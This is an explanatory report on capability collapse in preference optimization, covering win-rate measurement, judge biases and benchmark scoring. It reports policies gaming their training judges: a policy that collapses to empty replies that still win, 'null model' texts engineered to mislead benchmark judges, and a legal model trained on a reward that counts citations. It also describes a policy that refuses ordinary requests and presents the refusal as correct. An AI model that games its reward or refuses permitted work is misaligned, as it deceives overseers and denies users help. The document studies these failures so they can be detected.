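# Capability collapse in preference optimization: when win-rates rise and benchmark accuracy falls

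## Preference optimization, its proxies and what capability collapse means

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. Oh, Lee and colleagues (*Random Is Hard to Beat*, 2026) used it to make Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, give more harmless answers. DeBERTa, a small automatic judge, decided every comparison. After training, the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's on about 98% of prompts, but the trained model had lost about five points of accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

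Both numbers are correct. To see how they can go together, it helps to know what the training optimizes at each step.

### From pretraining to a reward model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The model gains most of its knowledge at this stage, but it only continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, training the model on prompts paired with good responses until it learns the question-and-answer format.

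Preference optimization usually comes next. Annotators read two responses to one prompt and mark the better one, which produces a preference pair with a chosen and a rejected response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this stage mainly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability. Developers therefore do not expect capability to fall.

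To learn from pairs, developers need a rule that connects preferences to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

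Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. A reward model is a network that developers train on preference pairs so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then becomes the policy, the model under training, and the reward model scores its responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built OpenAI's InstructGPT this way, with 40 contractors writing demonstrations and ranking outputs. The objective has two terms:

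$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize $J(\theta)$. The policy with those weights is $\pi_\theta$, the reward model is $r_\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ and the policy's responses $y$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on text that resembles the reference policy's output, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from such text.

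### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning step. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But the equation can also run backwards and express the reward through the policy:

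$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Fitting what remains to the preference data gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = g(y_w) - g(y_l), \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

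In this formula, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over the preference pairs. The log-ratio $g(y)$ is a response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. The preference margin $\Delta$ is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. The policy and the reference policy are identical at the start, so $\Delta$ is zero and every pair has a loss of about 0.69. Training widens the margins, and pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get more weight in each update.

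The loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. A policy can widen this margin while making both responses less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. Lambert notes that this happens in practice and that its exact consequences are poorly understood. The loss also has no term for the policy's accuracy on science questions or reading tests.

In the standard derivation, $\beta$ controls how far the optimal policy departs from the reference policy, with a smaller $\beta$ permitting larger departures. Suppose the reference policy assigns equal probability to two responses whose rewards differ by one. The optimal policy makes the higher-reward response about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$.

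This describes the optimum, and a real run may stop well short of it. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so at a fixed learning rate a very small $\beta$ weakens the updates and leaves the policy close to where it began. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model with plain gradient descent, the final KL divergence per token was 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$, but the policy barely moved at the smallest values. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW partly hide the effect. When $\beta$ is lowered, it is therefore better to measure the resulting drift than to infer it from the setting.

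### Online DPO

In its original form DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models. The policy changes during training and the pairs do not, so they resemble its own output less and less. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, proposed collecting fresh pairs throughout. Online DPO repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample two or more responses to each from the current policy.
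2. Choose which pairs of responses to label.
3. Ask the judge which response in each pair is better.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss on those pairs, keep the reference policy frozen, and start again with the updated policy.

The update treats the sampled responses and their labels as ordinary data; no gradient passes through the sampling or the judge. Oh and colleagues run the loop for 625 steps. In step 2 of each pass, they choose pairs either at random or with active preference learning (APL), which looks for the pairs expected to be most informative.

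Fresh pairs help. Human raters in the study by Guo and colleagues preferred online DPO's responses to those of the fixed-data version in about 59% to 64% of comparisons on three tasks, and many of the rest were ties. The same loop also gives the policy repeated access to the judge. If a new habit happens to score well, the judge marks responses that show it as chosen, and the update makes it more frequent in the next round of samples.

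### Why use a proxy, and how its errors become targets

Developers usually care about how people judge the responses, but using human judges in step 3 would require someone to read every new pair while the training run waits. Guo and colleagues dismiss this as prohibitively expensive. Instead, the judge is a proxy, which may be a reward model or a language model instructed to compare two responses. Both have learned from limited data. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

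Optimization selects for responses that the judge overrates, so the judge's errors do more harm than they would if they were random and nobody selected on them. Suppose a judge slightly overrates long responses. Training favors any change that raises the policy's score, and making responses longer may be easier than improving their content.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple model of this. Let the proxy score be true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among responses with proxy score $s$, expected true quality is

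$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If noise varies as much as quality does, half of any improvement in the score is noise. True quality still rises in this model, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller proxies on its labels, and optimized policies against those proxies. The larger model's score, which represented true quality, rose at first and then fell. Simple noise cannot produce that decline, so the proxies must also have made more systematic errors.

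More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The paper's experiments, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, fit the predicted form closely.

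Overoptimization also occurs in methods that do not train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) documents it in DPO and two related methods, for models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

### What counts as capability collapse

A run's proxy win-rate is the share of prompts on which the training judge prefers the policy's response to the reference policy's, so 0.5 means no gain. Its capability change is the policy's mean benchmark accuracy minus the starting model's, in percentage points. Capability collapse is a large fall in that accuracy during preference optimization, which this report sets at ten points or more, and capability loss is a smaller fall. The Qwen3-1.7B policy showed capability loss by this standard.

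Combining the two measurements gives four outcomes. The examples come from Oh and colleagues and are averages over three seeds (runs that differ only in their randomness).

| | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Win-rate above 0.5** | Improvement on both measures. Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa judge, helpfulness: 0.961 and +2.24 points | The judge reports a gain and capability declines. Qwen3-1.7B, DeBERTa judge, harmlessness: 0.979 and −5.33 points |
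| **Win-rate below 0.5** | No gain with the judge, capability intact. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 judge, instruction following with APL: 0.490 and +0.05 points | Both fall. Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork judge, instruction following: 0.459 and −10.44 points |

The lower-left example shows almost no change. None of these policies has more than 7 billion parameters, so the table illustrates the outcomes but cannot show how common each one is in larger models.

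The two outcomes on the right are different failures. When both measures fall, a developer watching only the win-rate will still see the problem and stop the run. The judge is also not rewarding the damaged policy, so it is more natural to suspect a breakdown in training first than exploitation of the judge. When the win-rate rises and accuracy falls, the usual measure of progress looks healthy throughout, and only a separate capability test reveals the loss.

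Averages across seeds can obscure this difference. The Llama-3.2-3B result in the lower right has standard deviations of 0.258 for the win-rate and 17.88 points for accuracy. Two seeds at about 0.61 with almost no change in accuracy, and a third at about 0.16 with a loss of some 31 points, would produce those figures. For the same model under the DeBERTa judge on harmlessness, the spread fits two seeds near 0.96 with small losses and one seed that failed on both measures, although the averages, a win-rate of 0.737 and a loss of 11.54 points, look like a rising win-rate with a collapse in accuracy. The Qwen3-1.7B spread is narrow enough that all three seeds must have won more comparisons and lost accuracy.

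### Neighbouring terms

Overoptimization means training against a proxy past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving. Aouad and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which true reward must fall as proxy reward rises. Both definitions compare the proxy with the preferences it imitates, and neither involves benchmark accuracy. Human labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, even for the version of InstructGPT that lost accuracy on public tests. Capability can therefore decline while outputs still improve on the intended preferences, and a better judge alone would not necessarily prevent that decline.

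In generation collapse, the text a policy writes becomes empty, repetitive or unrelated to the prompt. Oh and colleagues followed one such run with Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and Beaver-7B, a judge trained for safety. Average response length fell from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and to 4 after 300. From step 500 onwards, all 16 sampled responses were empty, and the proxy win-rate was above 0.70. An empty reply contains nothing harmful, which may be why the judge scored it well. Reading a few samples is enough to catch this failure, but it may not reveal that a fluent policy has become less accurate.

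"Alignment tax" is the older and broader name for any capability lost through alignment training. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, discussed it as a general concern and tested for it in a prompted model and in a model trained to imitate the prompted one, neither of which used preference optimization. Ouyang and colleagues then reported it for RLHF, with losses in reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, treated the tax as the forgetting of abilities learned in pretraining, and found that translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse as reward rose. Several years after the first of these observations, in 2026, Oh and colleagues called the split between win-rate and benchmark accuracy a "dissociation" and the resulting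 damage "capability collapse".

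## Measuring the win-rate

To calculate a win-rate, a developer takes a set of prompts, samples a response to each from the policy and from an opponent, and has a judge compare the two. Over $N$ prompts,

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{N}$$

A win-rate depends on the prompts, the opponent, the judge, and the rules for answer order, ties and length, so it is hard to interpret unless the developer states all of them.

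### Prompts and sampling error

A win-rate measures performance on the kinds of requests in its prompt set. A policy tuned for harmlessness may win on provocative questions but lose on coding questions. Papers in this area often use two public prompt sets. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-turn instructions, and Arena-Hard has 500 questions from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers.

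Any set of prompts is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different result. Without ties, the standard error of a win-rate whose true value is $w$ is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{N}}$$

With 805 prompts and a true win-rate of 50%, one standard error is about 1.8 points. A policy with no gain will score between about 46.5% and 53.5% in 19 out of 20 evaluations, so a reported 52% is very weak evidence of improvement. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

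Comparisons between two tuned policies need the same caution. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ranked ten models with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and resampled the prompts to see which adjacent models kept their order. Four of the nine adjacent pairs on AlpacaEval 2 and six of the nine on Arena-Hard were too close to separate. A perfectly repeatable judge would have left just as many unresolved, because most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts.

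The formula also leaves out variation between training runs. When Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the Skywork reward model and random pair selection, the win-rate averaged 0.609 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. Using more prompts would measure each policy's win-rate more precisely, but determining whether the method reliably produces a gain requires more seeds.

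### The opponent

The proxy win-rate uses the reference policy as the opponent, so 50% means no gain. Public benchmarks use a fixed outside model instead, so gain is measured from the starting model's win-rate rather than from 50%. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results on AlpacaEval 2, where the opponent is a version of GPT-4. The win-rate of a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B rose from 3.7% to 17.7% after DPO, a gain of 14 points, although the policy still lost most comparisons.

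An opponent can be too weak or too strong to be useful. If a policy beats its reference on 98% of 805 prompts, a better policy can improve on only the remaining 16. Consistent with this, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that, across several judges, agreement with other rankings, including a human one, was highest with opponents of medium strength and fell with weaker or stronger ones. For a long run, it therefore makes sense to keep the reference policy as one opponent and add a stronger one once the win-rate approaches 100%.

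### The judge

The newest or largest judge is not necessarily the most accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that moving from a 1.7-billion to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge raised accuracy on LLMBar, a set of difficult instruction-following comparisons, from 46% to 62%. Further increases in size brought smaller and less regular gains, and successive releases of the MiniMax model brought no reliable gain. A different judge led on each of the three datasets. Testing judges on a few hundred human-labelled pairs from the developer's own prompts is a better way to choose one than comparing release dates.

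Judges may also favour models from their own family. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests how well assistants anticipate unstated needs, originally used GPT-5.4 as its judge. On one part of the test, GPT-5.5 led the next model by 25.5 points under that judge, but by only 8.2 under Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 under Kimi K2.6. The margins under the two outside judges are rough because those judges saw only 50 dialogues.

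Even a fixed judge can give different verdicts on the same comparison. Ayyagari ran identical AlpacaEval 2 comparisons ten times at temperature zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 0.2% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These reversals mostly cancelled out over hundreds of prompts, and no model's win-rate crossed 50% between runs. They matter more when inspecting individual verdicts or comparing two nearly equal policies.

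Replacing the judge can have a much larger effect. OpenAI had retired the GPT-4 version that judged Arena-Hard in earlier work, so Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rescore the Llama-3-8B checkpoints released with SimPO, a 2024 preference-optimization method that needs no reference policy. The supervised fine-tuned model scored 26.4%. All eight preference-tuned versions scored lower, including SimPO at 20.1%, DPO at 16.3% and the weakest at 7.7%. On the newer Arena-Hard 2.0 prompts, the supervised fine-tuned model scored 9.2% and DPO scored 2.3%.

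Qu and colleagues note that these methods look better than the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, but rank in a different order than in earlier Arena-Hard reports. The older judge may have overrated habits learned in preference tuning, or GPT-4.1 may penalize them too heavily. Telling which is right would require human votes on the same responses. A new policy's score therefore can't be compared with a published score from another judge, but developers who save every response can at least score old and new policies with the same judge later.

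### Answer order and ties

A reward model scores each response separately, so order has no effect, but a language model that reads two responses together often favours one position. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) observed that the GPT-4 judge in AlpacaEval 2 tended to pick the first response.

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A developer who always puts the policy's response first will report a 60% win-rate for a policy that hasn't improved. Randomizing the order brings the expected win-rate back to 50%. Judging every pair in both orders does too. It takes twice as many judgments, but it also shows on which prompts the verdict depends on position, and the developer can count those as ties.

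Ayyagari reversed the order of the responses for 80 prompts and found the same overall winner under both judges tested. But one model was clearly stronger than the other. A policy early in training is much closer to its reference, so a judge's preference for one position is more likely to decide the outcome.

The win-rate also depends on how ties are counted. With 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, it is 55% if each tie counts as half a win, 57% if ties are dropped, and 40% if they count as failures to win. Ties usually count as half a win, which keeps 50% as the point of no difference. Some evaluations don't allow ties. Oh and colleagues, for example, required their GPT-5 judges to name a winner every time. Forcing a choice between equivalent responses adds noise, or a position bias if the order is fixed.

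### Length control

Many judges favour longer responses, and preference tuning often makes responses longer. AlpacaEval 2 therefore offers a length-controlled win-rate. As *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes it, the procedure fits a logistic regression that separates the effect of length from that of quality, then calculates the win-rate with the length difference set to zero. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{policy wins}) = \sigma(a + b\,d)$$

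where $d$ is the difference in length, $b$ is the judge's sensitivity to it, and the length-controlled win-rate is $\sigma(a)$. If $a = 0$ and the policy's extra length makes $bd$ equal to 0.4, the raw win-rate is about 60% and the controlled one is 50%.

Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. In Ayyagari's AlpacaEval 2 results, all three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose responses were 43% shorter. On prompts where each model's response was close in length to the fixed opponent's, two of the three judges ranked Claude higher. In other cases the correction makes little difference. In Qu and colleagues' tests, DPO raised a Llama-3-8B model's raw win-rate by 14.0 points and its length-controlled win-rate by 12.4.

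Recent judges still need to be checked for length bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-30B strongly favoured longer answers after the analysis accounted for content and citations, while the researchers who voted on the same pairs showed no significant preference for length. Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically to judge, showed almost no length preference. Telling the judges to avoid length bias left at least 97% of their verdicts unchanged, so a prompt instruction is a poor substitute for measuring the bias.

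The regression used for length control can remove part of a real gain when longer answers are better because they contain more useful information. Reporting both the raw and length-controlled win-rates shows how much the correction changes the result.

### Style, facts and constant outputs

Features other than length can also raise a score without improving the content. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four judges to rate responses on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall verdict. Across models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

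Better models may both write well and be more accurate, so this correlation alone does not prove that style drove the verdicts. To test this, the researchers edited one strong model's responses and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every response cut the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone cut it by 96% and compressing them cut it by 63%. Training a policy to win this judge's comparisons therefore puts little pressure on it to stay accurate.

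Feuer and colleagues then built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. They applied DPO to three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. In the run with the largest Arena-Hard gain, that score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 while world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. In the other two runs, Arena-Hard also rose, and world knowledge fell by 1.0 and 1.8 points. All three runs used the same preference dataset and model size, so they do not show whether the trade-off holds for others.

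Zheng and colleagues tested "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the prompt. Texts that simply tried to persuade the judge won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. A text engineered to mislead the judge reached a length-controlled win-rate of 86.5%, when the best verified entry on the leaderboard was at 57.5%. Its raw win-rate was 76.9%, which length control raised because the text was short. The same text scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, an 80-question test.

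The exact percentages in these 2024 results apply to judges that many developers have since replaced. The null models also needed a deliberate attacker. For preference optimization, it matters more whether training can lead a model to exploit such weaknesses without an attacker, as seems to have happened with the empty replies that won under Beaver-7B.

### Training judge by evaluating judge

The most important choice is whether to evaluate the policy with the same judge that trained it. Oh and colleagues mention a separate evaluating judge when describing their method, but they define the win-rate using the judge from each training setting. On that reading, the 98% win-rate for Qwen3-1.7B comes from DeBERTa evaluating a policy trained on DeBERTa's own labels. This shows that the optimization worked, but not whether anyone else would prefer the responses.

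*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores policies received from their training judges with the scores they received from gpt-oss-120b, the larger model those judges were trained to imitate. The judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and were used to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same policies had fallen sharply by the end.

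A grid makes this visible. Each row is a policy, each column is an evaluating judge, and the prompts and the opponent stay the same throughout. The numbers here are invented:

| Policy | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, sampled again | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Trained with judge A | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Trained with judge B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The first row is a control. A value far from 0.5 there would point to a fault in the procedure, such as an uncorrected position bias. In the second row, the win-rate drops by more than 40 points when another judge evaluates the policy, and neither outside judge's win-rate shows a gain, as expected when a policy exploits its own judge. The policy in the third row has a lower win-rate with its own judge, but the outside judges' results differ from it by only 3 and 4 points, which is within two standard errors for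 805 prompts. A developer should therefore prefer it to the policy with 0.95.

A developer with a single training run needs only one row, which requires a few thousand extra verdicts. At least one evaluating judge should come from a different model family and play no part in training or checkpoint selection. If the developer selects checkpoints by judge C's score, judge C is no longer independent.

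Real gains often carry over to other judges. For the Llama-3-8B models in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), win-rates from two judges that had supplied no training signal followed the expected order in seven of eight combinations of judge and benchmark. In the eighth, the order reversed by a margin of 0.005.

Judges can agree and still be wrong if they share a weakness. When Liu and colleagues used training judges that reasoned before scoring, the policies' scores also rose when gpt-oss-120b judged them. The researchers then read more than 100 responses from one of these, a Llama-3.1-8B policy, and found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that presented the refusal as correct. The same policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a newer version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Someone should read samples as well as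 running the grid of automatic judges, because no such grid would reliably have caught this behavior, while a person reading ten responses would have.

### Ranking accuracy and preference margin

Sampling responses and paying for verdicts takes time, so training logs often show two cheaper numbers. Both need only the policy's log-probabilities, and for the margin the reference policy's too, on preference pairs held out from training. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The other number is the preference margin $\Delta$ from the DPO loss. An invented pair shows how they can disagree:

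| Log-probability | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| Trained policy | −42 | −36 | −6 |
| Change (log-ratio) | −2 | −6 | $\Delta = 4$ |

The margin is positive, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. The policy is still about 400 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. Training code sometimes logs the share of pairs with a positive margin as "reward accuracy". This pair would count as correct by that measure but wrong in ranking accuracy.

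Such pairs are common. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most of the preference-tuned models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. On one of these datasets, four 7-billion-parameter models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for response length. Perfectly optimizing the training objective would have given a median of 93% to 99% without that adjustment. The researchers also followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through DPO training. At its lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

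A policy can improve even when its ranking accuracy is low, and its margin can grow without its responses getting better. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win-rate rose together while the policy stayed near its reference, then moved in opposite directions once it had drifted far from it. Ranking accuracy is easy to compute, but it is least reliable late in an aggressive training run, when a developer most needs a warning.

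Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a theoretical reason to prefer the win-rate. They set two conditions for an evaluation that rests on preference data alone. When there is one prompt and one response on each side, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the policy's response. When there are many, each prompt and response must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only one family of measures meets both conditions:

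$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\Big[h\big(p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the opponent and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. When $h$ is the identity, the expression is the ordinary win-rate. Ranking accuracy and the margin fail the second condition because they use stored responses, which the policy may almost never generate. The DPO loss on a fixed dataset has the same problem, so lowering it may not raise the win-rate. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win-rate.

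The proof has two limitations. First, the probability $p$ in the formula describes the preferences of the people whose preferences matter, and a proxy judge only estimates it. Second, even if we know $p$ exactly, a policy that makes more errors can have a higher win-rate if the people comparing responses prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

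## Measuring the change in capability

Capability change is the policy's benchmark accuracy minus the starting model's. This difference is easy to misread because the scoring method can affect it more than training does.

### How a harness scores multiple-choice questions

Developers usually run these tests with a harness, a program that presents many benchmarks to a model in a standard way. Oh and colleagues used the LM Evaluation Harness. For a multiple-choice question, the harness attaches each option to the question in turn, adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to the option's tokens, and takes the highest-scoring option as the model's answer, so the model doesn't write anything. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) describes this as ranking a fixed set of choices. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, so closed models in that study wrote out their answers instead.

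For a question $x$ and an option $a$ with tokens $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, the score is

$$s(a) = \sum_j \log p(a_j \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

Each extra token lowers the sum, so this score favors short options. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note from the research group that maintains the harness, therefore defines two accuracies. The one called acc picks the option with the highest $s(a)$. The other, acc_norm, first divides $s(a)$ by the option's length in bytes, which makes the result independent of how a model splits text into tokens. In this invented example, the question is why a metal spoon gets hot in soup:

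| Option | Bytes | Log-probability | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| it melts | 8 | −9 | −1.13 |
| it is magnetic | 14 | −14 | −1.00 |
| the soup is salty | 17 | −17 | −1.00 |
| heat travels through the metal | 30 | −15 | −0.50 |

The model gets this question wrong under acc and right under acc_norm. Oh and colleagues measure capability change as the change in mean acc_norm over seven tests.

Dividing by length can also overcorrect. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that it often creates a bias towards longer answers. Preference tuning often makes a policy more likely to write long text, so acc_norm could move a little even if the policy's knowledge has not changed. Both acc and acc_norm are computed from the same log-probabilities, so reporting both requires no extra model runs.

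The layout of the question matters more. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) distinguishes several layouts, including one that lists the options in the prompt with letters and scores only the letters. To do well in this layout, the model must also match its answer to a label. Published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama-3-8B are about 60% when the harness scores the text of each option and about 79% when it scores letters. That gap is almost twice the ten-point drop that counts as capability collapse here, so comparing two models is only meaningful if both were tested with the same layout.

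### The chance floor

A model that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. The seven tests used by Oh and colleagues have different numbers of options:

| Test | What the model chooses | Options | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Answer to an elementary science question | 4 | 25% |
| ARC-Easy | Answer to a school science question | about 4 | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer to a harder school science question | about 4 | 25% |
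| HellaSwag | Most plausible continuation of a passage | 4 | 25% |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fits a blank | 2 | 50% |
| PIQA | Better of two ways to do a physical task | 2 | 50% |
| BoolQ | Yes or no, about a passage | 2 | 50% |

Guessing on all seven gives an average of

$$\frac{4 \times 25 + 3 \times 50}{7} \approx 36\%$$

A model that starts at 65% and loses 28 points is therefore scoring at about chance, and further damage from training would barely lower its score on this suite. Several of Oh and colleagues' averages and spreads are consistent with one seed in three losing 28 to 31 points, about the drop from 65% to chance.

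A capability change is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy, because the same number of points can mean different amounts of damage. A fall from 65% to 55% removes about a third of the accuracy above chance, while a fall from 50% to 40% removes about 70% of it.

A damaged model may also favor one answer instead of guessing evenly. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ's validation set are "yes", so a model can score 62% by always choosing "yes", or 38% by always choosing "no", without using the passage. Averaging can also hide damage. A 28-point fall on one of the seven tests lowers the mean by only four points if the other scores hold steady.

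### What each kind of test can miss

Because the harness doesn't require the policy to write an answer, a policy can pass these tests after it has stopped producing usable text. Suppose training teaches a policy to end its reply immediately 99.9% of the time, without changing the relative probabilities of the other tokens. Users would almost always receive an empty reply, but the log-probability of every option would fall by the same amount, about 6.9. This leaves the ranking under acc unchanged and shifts the ranking under acc_norm somewhat towards longer options, because the same penalty is spread over more bytes.

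Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, report a model that got much worse on tests of its written responses but slightly better on tests scored from log-probabilities. They used DPO to train four sets of added weights for Qwen2.5-7B, each for a different value such as honesty, and merged them. Before a final round of training repaired the merged model, its win-rate on Arena-Hard was 0.3%, compared with 29.8% for the original model. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether written responses follow instructions, fell from 39.7% to 20.0%. But its score on TruthfulQA, which was computed from log-probabilities, rose from 33.7% to 36.5%, and its score on a similarly scored preference test rose slightly. Merging caused this damage, and neither of the tests that missed it measures general knowledge. The seven tests above use the same scoring method, though, so they can also miss damage to a model's written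 responses.

Tests with written answers can understate accuracy because a program has to find the answer in the response, and it counts a correct answer in an unexpected form as wrong. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) scored the same model responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two extraction rules and got accuracies of 23.2% and 56.6%. Gains can be misleading for the same reason. Kim and Lee attribute part of a large GSM8K improvement to better compliance with the answer format.

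The most extreme example comes from legal reasoning. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a response for scoring above others to the same prompt. The score depended on the number of citations, legal terms and words in the response, not on whether the answer was correct. They then tested the trained model on 320 yes-or-no questions, with instructions to end each response with a line giving the answer.

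| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy among readable answers | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The first row is the product of the other two. If accuracy among readable answers had stayed at 55.6%, the missing answers alone would have reduced overall accuracy to about 6%, so they account for the whole fall. Even without this breakdown, a score of 7% on balanced yes-or-no questions shows that most answers are missing or systematically reversed, because guessing on every question would score about 50%.

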